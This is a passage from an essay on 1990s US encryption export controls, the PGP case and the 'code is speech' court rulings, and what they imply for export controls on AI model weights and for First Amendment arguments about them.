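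The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for the meeting at which the experts prepared this advice. Some of the experts' estimates also overstated how easily keys could be broken. Clayton judged that they had overrated the programmable chips of 1996, but correcting this would change the necessary key length by only a couple of bits. They had predicted that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. The EFF's machine cost slightly less and would have averaged nearly five days, almost 40 times as long. That difference amounts to only five or six bits, so correcting for it would lower the recommendation from 90 bits to about 85, and 40 bits would still have been unsafe.

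### What the limit cost

The limit harmed foreign customers most directly, because they had weaker protection than Americans who used the same products. American companies with partners abroad had the same problem. The National Research Council heard of a break-in at a multinational company's customer-support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have protected the files, but the export rules had made it hard to install there. A Chinese company owned the site, so the usual exception for American-controlled firms did not easily apply.

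The rules also affected software that they did not restrict. Programs that only check a user's identity could use strong cryptography freely, since they hide nothing from an eavesdropper. Kerberos, one of the best-known programs for checking identity, also had a small optional part for encrypting messages. It was usually distributed as source code over the internet. To avoid falling under the controls, most sites that offered Kerberos removed all its cryptographic code, including the code that checked identity. As far as the council knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on whether this was necessary.

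Companies that kept strong encryption in their domestic products had to build and maintain two versions. Kaufman wrote that making the two editions of Notes work together "came at no small cost." Each user of the International Edition needed two pairs of public and private keys, a long pair for proving identity and a shorter one for secrecy, because the limit applied only to secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explained that other companies avoided the expense by selling the weaker product everywhere, so the export rules influenced what Americans could buy.

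The cost in lost sales is much harder to establish. One of the more specific estimates comes from *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz* (1996), which Netscape's general counsel gave to Congress that September. Citing the company's own sales forecasts, Katz said it would lose at least $40 million in European sales that year. She also said that Deutsche Telekom had wanted Netscape's 128-bit software for a national health network in which patients would carry their encrypted medical records on a card. Netscape could not supply it, and Katz said a German company would build the software instead.

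Katz was testifying in favor of a bill to loosen the controls, and she also represented two trade associations. A sales forecast shows what a company hoped to sell, and some of those customers might have chosen another supplier anyway. Still, $40 million is plausible for one fast-growing company, and she left out mass-market products. Her warning that Netscape might lose over a billion dollars by 2000 was much more speculative.

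The largest figures came from industry-wide forecasts. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies including IBM and AT&T, sponsored a study that put the loss at up to $60 billion. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) reproduces a newspaper's summary of the study. The study forecast that American companies would sell $200 billion worth of computer systems in 2000 and estimated that the controls would cost them up to 30 percent of that. It therefore counted the price of whole computer systems, most of which had nothing to do with encryption.

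Even some opponents of the controls found this hard to believe. In *Re: A little skepticism over $60 billion* (1996), one of them asked whether purchasing managers would really turn down IBM mainframes and Windows because no secure encryption program anywhere would run on them. A customer could buy the American computer and get the encryption from someone else. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, later forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion from 1998 through 2002. That forecast too included indirect effects, such as lower sales of networking equipment if people did not trust electronic commerce.

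Lost sales also differ from the loss to the country, because programmers whose product cannot be exported can do other work, though it is probably less profitable. On this basis, Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a report for Congress, estimated that the economy lost between 5 and 35 percent of the value of the lost sales. He cited a 1995 study that put sales lost to export controls at $10 billion to $40 billion. That range covered machine tools, powerful computers and many other products as well as encryption, yet even its upper end was below the $60 billion that the industry's study attributed to encryption controls alone. If the $60 billion were correct, Elwell's percentages would imply an economic cost of $3 billion to $21 billion. He left out any lasting harm to innovation, which might be much larger but which nobody could measure well.

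Some companies almost certainly lost important contracts because of the controls, but the forecasts of losses in the tens of billions are poor evidence of the total. Each came from multiplying a guess about how customers would behave by a forecast for a very large market, and the companies that stood to gain from repeal paid for at least one of them.

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had appreciably slowed the use of encryption around the world, partly because American products were so dominant. Kaufman, an opponent of the controls, conceded in 1996 that most ordinary communications still traveled unencrypted and that by this measure the controls had succeeded. How much the controls contributed is uncertain. Few people used encryption inside the United States either, where nothing prevented them, and the council thought that general indifference to security was probably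 part of the reason.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015 and 2016

The government dropped the limit in 2000, but the weak options remained in web software. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three attacks that exploited them, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN. All three threatened connections between up-to-date browsers and servers, including connections made by Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect.

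*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described FREAK, a flaw involving the 512-bit cap on public keys from the 1992 conditions. Many servers still supplied a 512-bit "export" key on request, and a programming error made several browsers accept one they had not requested. When the researchers announced the flaw in March 2015, a University of Michigan scan found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export keys, as did 26.3 percent of all secure web servers.

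By then a 512-bit key offered very little protection. Researchers first publicly broke one in 1999, and according to Clayton, the main computation took 5.2 months on 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer. In 2015 Valenta, Cohney and colleagues showed in *Factoring as a Service* that a non-expert could break one in under four hours with $75 of rented computing.

Two months after FREAK, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, which described the Logjam attack. Logjam targeted the export version of Diffie-Hellman, the other common method by which two computers agree on a key. Unlike FREAK, it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even browsers without programming errors were vulnerable. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4 percent of those with secure connections still accepted the weak option, and most of these used the same 512-bit number. After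 a week of preparation against that number, an attacker could break individual connections to 7 percent of the popular secure sites in about a minute each.

The DROWN attack affected the most servers. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) reported that 33 percent of all secure web servers were vulnerable, and 22 percent of those with trusted certificates. The attack exploited SSL version 2, a 1995 protocol that included 40-bit export ciphers. Modern browsers no longer used the protocol, but many servers still accepted it. A website that had disabled it was still at risk if its private key was also used on a mail server that accepted it. The researchers decrypted a modern connection in under eight hours for $440.

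The weak options had survived because they appeared harmless. New browsers and servers normally chose strong encryption, so website operators had little reason to remove an old setting that might help someone with an old browser. Software makers often left the settings on by default. The attacks succeeded because an outsider could make two computers use the weak option, or otherwise exploit it, when neither needed it.

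If the government had raised the limit by two bits every three years, new products might have kept roughly the protection that 40 bits gave in 1992. The increases would not have helped anyone who kept an old product or ran a server that still had to communicate with one. Blaze and colleagues noted that ciphers often stay in use for decades and outlast the products that first contain them. A limit therefore has to permit keys long enough to resist the computers attackers will have by the end of a cipher's use, but a government that wants to read messages now will not want keys that long.

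Rules for AI have also used fixed numbers. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The difficulty of correcting a restriction after release depends largely on whether the developer still controls the copies people use. A developer whose closed model blocks the wrong biology requests can correct it for every user at once, but Netscape could not replace browsers that people had already installed, and AI developers have the same problem with downloaded weights.

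## PGP: enforcing a control on software that can be copied

Netscape and Lotus obeyed the 40-bit limit because they sold their products openly and had a lot to lose. Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, gave away his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He released it in June 1991, and people were soon using it around the world. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether anyone had broken the arms export rules, then closed the case without charging anyone.

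### Release and spread

Zimmermann wrote PGP in a hurry. In 1991 the Senate was considering a crime bill with a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he said he had wanted the American public to have encryption before it became illegal, and had made PGP free so that it would spread widely. He built the program from published research, including work on public-key cryptography. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Cipher Probe* (Bulkeley, 1994), writing PGP took six months of 12-hour days and used up his family's savings.

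On June 5, 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service that political activists all over the world could reach. Kelly Goen posted it to many dial-up bulletin boards and to a group on Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose servers automatically passed new messages to one another. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the servers sent the file.

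Programmers from many countries volunteered to improve PGP. In September 1992 they and Zimmermann released version 2.0, which ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. It also had a much stronger cipher, with 128-bit keys. At the time, the government freely approved exports only of software with keys of up to 40 bits. Two years later, very little of Zimmermann's code was left.

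Both sides of the dual-use argument soon had real cases to cite. Bulkeley reported that a human rights worker was teaching activists in El Salvador and Guatemala to use PGP, and that rebels in Burma had adopted it after captured documents led to arrests, torture and deaths. Police in Sacramento could not read a convicted pedophile's encrypted diary, which they thought might help them investigate a child-pornography ring.

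### The investigation

US Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in 1993 about how PGP had gone overseas. That September, the US Attorney's office in San Jose told him he was the target of a criminal investigation. His lawyer said Zimmermann could face up to 51 months in prison.

Zimmermann testified to a House subcommittee a few weeks later (Zimmermann, 1993, *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*). He refused on his lawyer's advice to answer questions about the case, but he attacked the export rules at length. He asked whether a Boeing executive had potentially committed a federal crime by taking PGP on a laptop to the Paris air show to write to the office in Seattle.

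The US Attorney, Michael Yamaguchi, closed the investigation on January 11, 1996. In his announcement, reproduced in CDT's *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996), he declined to prosecute "any individuals" over the 1991 posting and gave no reason. The usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions would have expired that June in any case. William Keane, the prosecutor who had overseen the case, stressed that the law had not changed. He said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first."

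### Exporting the source code on paper

While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann and MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. They had a precedent in a March 1994 State Department ruling that the department had no authority over *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing encryption source code, because the book was in the public domain. But Robinson (1994), who directed the department's export licensing office, wrote that the ruling did not cover two disks of the same kind of code that readers could order from the author. The engineer Phil Karn, who had asked for the ruling, later went to court over a disk.

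Zimmermann (1995) openly described the plan in *Author's preface to the book*. People could scan the pages and use character-recognition software to turn them back into a program, and the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

MIT Press sent the proofs to the State Department in January 1995 and asked it to confirm that the arms rules did not apply. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, the book's editor said he called every week or two and got no decision. On June 6, the press shipped the book to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. The same day, an official told the editor that the Commerce Department saw no military application, but that the NSA wanted to control the book under the arms rules. The official could not put the NSA's view in writing. The book sold out two printings, and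 the government never replied or tried to stop the sales.

Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that students there had scanned the whole book by September. He was still checking whether he could legally publish the result. He planned to keep the page images and every intermediate file to prove that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download.

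The Commerce Department kept the distinction between paper and disk in its December 1996 rule. The rule controlled encryption software because of its function rather than the information it conveyed. A computer can compile source code from a disk at once, but somebody has to turn a printed page back into a file first. Officials knew that scanners were reducing the effort this took, and the rule reserved the Bureau of Export Administration's option to control printed code that a machine could scan. The bureau never imposed such a control, which would have come very close to banning a book.

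PGP's users tested the distinction between printed and electronic code in 1997. Zimmermann's new company published the source code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. The Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher and others bought a set in the United States in mid-June, took it to Norway and scanned it. On August 11 they posted an exact copy of the code on the University of Oslo's website. PC Week's *Encryption detour discovered* (1997) noted that they had broken no American law, although sending the same code on a disk would have been illegal. The printers of later volumes made scanning easier by marking tabs and extra spaces with small symbols that a scanner could recognize.

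So people who wanted to obey the rule had to wait about eight weeks. Others got the program sooner, because although MIT's download page for version 5.0 was meant to block requests from abroad, a copy was on a Dutch server before the Norwegians had finished scanning.

### Proof, recall and punishment

To convict Zimmermann, prosecutors would have had to connect him to an export. He had given a file to two friends, and other people's computers had carried it abroad. In 1994 he said that he had neither sent PGP overseas nor posted it himself, and he would not name the friend who had posted it. The arms export law made only willful violations a crime. The ineffective "US only" label suggested that he had not intended an export, but the posting on Peacenet, which had readers abroad, might have suggested the opposite. As CDT noted, no court had decided whether posting a file on the internet was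 an export.

The Commerce Department settled that question in December 1996 by broadening its definition of export to cover online posting. A posting was exempt if the poster took precautions, which included checking that each computer requesting the file was in the United States and making each user acknowledge the export rules. Prosecutors no longer needed to trace a file's route out of the country if they could show who had posted it. But they still had to find that person, and anyone could download a lawful copy in the United States and repost it anonymously abroad.

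A conviction would not have recovered any copies of PGP. When customs officers seize a smuggled machine tool, the smuggler has one fewer, but deleting one copy of a file leaves every other copy intact. Anyone who still has the file can make more copies, equally good, at almost no cost. Nobody keeps a list of the copies. By the late 1990s, PGPi, the Oslo archive of PGP's international versions, had public mirrors in at least 16 other countries, and private users had many more copies on their own disks. A government could have recalled the program only by getting every holder to delete it, and most of them were outside its jurisdiction.

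PGP also worked without further help from its author. The buyer of an exported jet engine needs spare parts for years, which gives the supplier's government some influence after the sale, but a PGP user needed only a computer. If the government had stopped Zimmermann from releasing new versions, foreign volunteers with the source code could have written them.

Another difficulty is that prosecuting a popular author advertises the program. Zimmermann wrote in his 1994 preface that PGP's "forbidden" flavor had made it more popular, and that journalists followed the case because they might one day face prison for publishing online. He is not a neutral witness, and the program had already spread widely before Customs took an interest. But the Wall Street Journal described him as a folk hero while a grand jury was examining the case. Prosecutors would have had to ask a jury to imprison him for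 giving away software that human rights groups relied on.

### The effect on other developers

The investigation was more successful as a warning. The best evidence is a footnote Zimmermann later added to his preface, where he disclosed that Hal Finney had helped write PGP 2.0. Zimmermann left Finney out of the acknowledgments in 1994 because he lived in the United States, within reach of prosecutors, but thanked Peter Gutmann and Branko Lankester, who worked abroad. Finney was careful about taking credit for PGP, but he did not give up cryptography. In 1995, while the investigation was still under way, he publicly issued the challenge to break Netscape's encryption.

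Institutions were cautious too. When MIT began distributing PGP 2.6 in May 1994, it used a server with restrictions meant to prevent exports, according to Zimmermann (1994). Users had to log in, answer questions and collect the files from a directory with a temporary name. MIT Press asked for a ruling on the book but published it without one. Other distributors of encryption software had used similar restrictions, so MIT might have taken these steps even without the investigation.

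Ending the case without an explanation may have prolonged its deterrent effect. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel told AP (1996) that officials wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but that they still "want everyone scared." A trial might have ended in an acquittal or a ruling that publishing code was lawful. Because there was no trial, a programmer considering a similar release had only Keane's advice, which was to ask the State Department.

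It is hard to tell how many programmers gave up on a project, because unwritten software leaves no record. Patents also limited the use of PGP. RSA Data Security said that Zimmermann had used its patented method without permission, and it wrote to people it caught using the program. Bulkeley reported that few companies therefore used PGP and that many universities and online services kept it off their computers. The letters were effective against organizations with lawyers and something to lose, much as the 40-bit limit had been against Netscape, but they did not keep PGP from individuals.

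### Comparison with AI model weights

Leaked model weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files.

Model weights are much larger than PGP, but their size does little to prevent copying. Large open-weight models now have around a trillion weights, including Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in roughly a day. Printing it would be impractical, however. At 4,000 characters per page and two characters per byte, it would fill about 500 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP 5.0.

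Running the model is harder than copying it, because a computer needs to keep nearly all the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a chip designed for AI, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. Eight H200s have just enough to hold Kimi K2, and Moonshot recommended at least 16 for handling long documents. Sixteen cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer.

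But few people need to buy the chips. In 2025 some cloud companies rented them for about $3 an hour each, so 16 cost around $50 an hour. Users can also store each weight less precisely, in half a byte, which halves the memory needed but reduces quality somewhat. Hobbyists have run compressed models of this size, slowly, on a pair of expensive desktop computers. The cost of hardware therefore excludes most casual users but not a small group with several thousand dollars, and smaller models need much less. When users rent chips, a government can at least go to the cloud company, which has their payment details and can close their accounts.

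Training a model from scratch is a far greater obstacle. Zimmermann told the Senate that PGP "could have popped up anywhere," which is plausible for a program that one person wrote in six months from published papers. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, said the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Developers of the strongest closed models spend far more. Few organizations can do this, and officials can identify most of them in advance. Those companies also have staff, investors and contracts to protect, so they are easier to threaten than Zimmermann was.

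A control on weights is therefore easier to enforce before release than the control on PGP was. After release, the cost of training offers very little protection, because someone with a copy can modify the model for a small fraction of that cost. A leaked model will fall behind newer ones, but it remains as capable of helping with a dangerous task as when it leaked.

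## Court cases over encryption code and what they mean for model weights

Because prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, no judge had to decide whether the government could stop him from publishing PGP. Three other Americans sued to get an answer. Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk of source code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish a cipher he had invented. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. People now cite these cases for the principle that "code is speech", and lawyers who argue about AI model weights start from the same court opinions.

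The judges had to decide whether source code is speech under the First Amendment and, if so, which test the government's restriction had to pass. A rule aimed at ideas or messages gets strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A rule that is aimed at something else and restricts speech only incidentally gets the easier O'Brien test, from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

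The other question was how the licensing system worked. Even where the government may restrict some speech, it cannot make everyone ask permission from an official who has no deadline and no clear criteria. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set three conditions for such systems: officials must decide within a short, definite time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government, not the speaker, must go to court and prove its case. A licensing system can therefore be unconstitutional even if officials have good reasons for some refusals.

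### Karn's disk

A week after the State Department cleared the textbook *Applied Cryptography* for export in March 1994, Karn asked about a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department classified the disk as a "defense article" on the Munitions List, which also covered tanks and body armor. Karn appealed twice within the department, which rejected his second appeal in June 1995.

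In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government on every claim. Karn's most natural argument was that officials had acted arbitrarily by treating the same text differently in a book and on a disk. Federal law normally lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court, but the arms export law barred courts from reviewing which items the government designates as defense articles. Karn argued that the bar covered only the general list, not a ruling that a particular disk was on it. Richey disagreed, partly because otherwise every exporter who got an unwelcome answer could sue. He therefore never decided whether treating the book and the disk differently was reasonable.

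Both sides agreed that Karn could still bring constitutional claims. Richey called them "meritless" and held that the control on the disk was content-neutral and passed the O'Brien test. He regarded the dispute as a policy matter for Congress and the president.

While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. In 1997 the appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under the new rules. By then other judges were disagreeing about those rules. In 1998 Karn's law firm told the court that a judge in Ohio had just ruled against Junger and expressly disagreed with the California judge who had ruled for Bernstein (Venable, 1998).

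### Bernstein's cipher

Bernstein's program, Snuffle, filled fewer than four printed pages. He meant it partly as a comment on the export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. Such a function turns any input into a short, fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. Snuffle showed how to turn any of several published hash functions into a cipher, so Bernstein thought it absurd to control ciphers but not hash functions.

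In June 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could post his encryption code to an online discussion group, according to *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003). The department said he needed a license for the source code, for instructions in ordinary English and even for his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and compared programming languages to German and French. That December she held that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone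 else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended that order two weeks later while the government appealed.

In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. They write it for others to read, and it expresses a method more precisely than English can. Colleagues can also compile the code and test whether the method is secure. She thought nobody would doubt that requiring mathematicians to get a license before publishing equations was a prior restraint.

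The government replied that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of what it taught. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that even one drop of "direct functionality" removes the protection that expression would otherwise have. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech. People now routinely direct AI models in plain English, so her example is no longer hypothetical.

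The licensing system also lacked proper safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, and as Fletcher noted, the rules gave them no more specific guidance. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time". The applicant could not then ask a court to review the decision.

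The panel emphasized that its ruling was narrow, covering source code as cryptographers used it and leaving open whether object code was speech. Fletcher also did not decide whether strict scrutiny or a milder standard applied, because the missing safeguards were enough to invalidate the rules. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that code also has a functional purpose that the First Amendment does not protect, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

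Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought most people who obtain encryption source code want to encrypt messages, not discuss how the code works. The export rules covered hardware as well as software, but not printed articles, so in his view they did not target expression. He thought Bernstein might be able to challenge how officials had applied the rules to him, but could not ask a court to strike down the whole system.

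On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) withdrew it and announced in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that a larger group of judges would rehear the case. The government loosened its rules for published source code in January 2000, before the rehearing, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel.

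Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that the loosened rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October, a Justice Department lawyer assured the court that officials did not want an email from researchers every time they changed an algorithm. Patel ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, as he could not show that the rules threatened him personally. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003), published when the last of the litigation ended in October 2003, reported that she told him he could return if the government made a concrete threat. He promised to return if officials began harassing security researchers.

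*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Alan Rozenshtein, 2024) states that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead records three more years of litigation, a judgment for the government and no relief for Bernstein. In practice he could publish his encryption program, Snuffle, but no ruling entitled him to do so.

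### Junger's course materials

Junger had written a textbook on computers and the law. The government told him he could export the printed book without a license but needed one to export the encryption programs in electronic form. In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him. Gwin accepted that programmers sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought the great majority of people export it for what it does. In that respect, he wrote, encryption software was "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware that does encryption."

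The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed Gwin in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know about programming. But the judges did not say that Junger should win. They said that what the code does might justify regulating it, and that courts should weigh this under an intermediate test like O'Brien's. They also acknowledged that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not show whether it did in this case. Since the government had just changed its rules, they sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new ones.

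Orin Kerr, another law professor, thought this reasoning would protect too much. As Rozenshtein recounts, Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain how a padlock works is with the padlock itself. If every object that conveys information about itself counts as speech, the First Amendment covers everything. The Sixth Circuit could answer that programmers write source code for one another to read, whereas locksmiths do not usually communicate by exchanging padlocks. That answer depends on how people use the object, and on that basis the case for protecting model weights is much weaker than the case for protecting source code.

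### What the rulings settled

The phrase "code is speech" overstates what the courts decided. No appeals court struck down the encryption controls in a binding ruling. The Ninth Circuit's opinion against them never took effect. The Sixth Circuit's decision is still binding in its four states, but it protects source code without deciding how far the government may restrict it. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* describes Patel's 1997 ruling as the leading case on encryption and free speech. Because Patel was a trial judge, her ruling does not bind other judges, though they may well find it persuasive.

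Later cases made it clearer that the government can restrict code even when the First Amendment covers it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine that had posted a program for removing copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the copyright law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The order also came from a judge after a trial in which the publisher could defend himself, whereas Bernstein had objected to needing an official's permission before publishing.

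The case closest to a leak of model weights concerned files for 3D-printing a pistol. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, the Texas company that had posted the files, to take them down while officials considered whether the arms rules applied. The company sued and asked for permission to post the files while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that if Defense Distributed posted the files and eventually lost, they would stay online forever, whereas if it waited and eventually won, it could still post them. One judge dissented and, as Rozenshtein notes, relied on *Corley* for the view that the First Amendment protects such files.

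The same reasoning would favor the government in an early dispute over open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released either. But a temporary ban would also harm the developer. AI models become outdated so quickly that one held back during two years of litigation might have little value by the time the developer won.

### Whether model weights are speech

None of these cases involved model weights. In early 2024, after press reports that the Commerce Department might put export controls on AI systems, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the software organization Mozilla led a group of civil-liberties organizations and academics in warning the department against such controls. The group cited the encryption cases to argue that courts might find that controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

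Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks those cases count against protecting model weights as speech. Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Nobody writes model weights, and nobody can read them. To show this, he set the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert sees only a list of numbers in the weights. People distribute weights so that a computer can run the model, which makes them much more like object code than source code.

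He also considered the argument that weights are scientific data. The First Amendment may protect such data, including the raw output of a seismograph, which is as hard to read as weights are. He answered that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. He accepted that the First Amendment would apply in some cases, such as when a person posts weights to protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win under the O'Brien test.

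This is probably the better reading of the encryption cases for most releases of weights, but it is less convincing for research. Fletcher valued source code partly because other scientists could compile it and test the author's claims, and AI researchers often publish weights for the same reason. Researchers may report that a training method makes a model safer, but nobody outside their laboratory can properly check the result without the model. A researcher forbidden to release the weights can still publish the paper and code, though Fletcher thought that having another way to express an idea did not excuse a prior restraint.

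Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for much stronger protection, though only for language models. He separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, which courts have let the government regulate fairly freely, but the weights are data that represent an enormous body of human speech. Developers also choose what goes into that body of speech and how much each part counts. Paradis compares this to editing, which the Supreme Court had just protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange their users' posts.

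Paradis does not think it matters that weights are unreadable. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, he argues, but the government could not ban a song by regulating the disc. To show how training data can express a point of view, he says that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained only on transcripts from MSNBC, Fox's left-leaning rival.

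Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, reject the idea that a general-purpose model expresses its developer's views. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a subject OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. It can also name the best Beatle, even if everyone at the company disagrees. Developers build these models to discuss nearly anything, including ideas they have never considered or would reject.

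The compact disc is a weak analogy for the same reason. A CD player reproduces a musician's recording, but a language model produces new text that its developer did not write and often could not predict. Paradis acknowledges the difference but doubts that it matters under current law. His comparison with editing is more persuasive against some laws than others. A law that required models to praise the government would interfere directly with choices about what a model should express. The three professors agree that courts should strike down a law that forbade models to criticize the government. A law against releasing a model that can design a dangerous virus targets a capability, regardless of what opinions the model produces.

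The two sides are also closer on the practical outcome than their titles suggest. Paradis accepts that a law can survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake, so even on his view the government might be able to block the release of a specific model if it had good evidence of the danger. He is much more skeptical of laws that single out models by their size, as the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule did, whether or not a given model could do anything dangerous. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it used the amount of computing as a substitute for danger, while a rough measure might be enough under the O'Brien test.

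That rule exempted published weights, so it never tested the argument. A company that wants to ship private weights to its own data center abroad is moving a product, not trying to communicate. A researcher who wanted to publish weights alongside a paper, as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, would have the best claim, but US export rules have so far not restricted such publication.

EFF, which helped bring Bernstein's case, still uses the slogan. When it criticized the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, it acknowledged that AI raises new questions but maintained that restricting access to models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption. EFF made a different First Amendment argument in a separate dispute, after the Pentagon effectively barred its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. It argued that the Pentagon was punishing the company for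 publicly refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. A company making this kind of claim does not have to show that weights are speech, because the government allegedly punished it for its own statements.

### Biological models

The argument from human speech does not extend to a model that learned only from DNA or protein sequences. Paradis acknowledges this, and assumes that a protein-folding model gets whatever protection scientific data gets. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein give protein design as an example of an entirely non-expressive use of AI. Proteins are not speech, although biologists sometimes call these systems "protein language models" because of how they are trained.

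The argument from editing might partly apply to biological models. Their developers also decide what data to include, and some leave out the sequences of viruses that infect humans. Copyright law can protect an original selection of facts even though it does not protect the facts themselves. But biologists usually choose training data to make a model more accurate or, when they leave out viruses, less dangerous, and few choose it to make a point to an audience.

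Academics often release the weights of biological models with a paper so that other laboratories can check and build on the work. Their situation is closer to Bernstein's than a chatbot company's is. Even a judge who found that the weights are mainly a tool might therefore be troubled by a system that made biologists ask permission to publish their research. To reduce this legal risk, the government could require licenses only for the weights of models with specific dangerous abilities, and exempt papers, training code and other models.

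### A user's right to a model's answers

Users of a closed model receive only its answers, which raises two separate questions. One is whether the answers count as exports when the user is abroad. The other, a constitutional question, is whether a person has a right to receive them even if a machine's output is nobody's speech.

The Supreme Court has protected the rights of readers independently of the rights of writers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, so it did not need to decide whether foreign governments had any right to send it. Users of AI models could make a similar argument. Rozenshtein accepts a version of it, reasoning that the government could not ban the sale of a video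 game just because it comes as object code, and that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who could not otherwise use a model. But most people use AI through a website or an app, so a restriction on weights alone takes little away from them.

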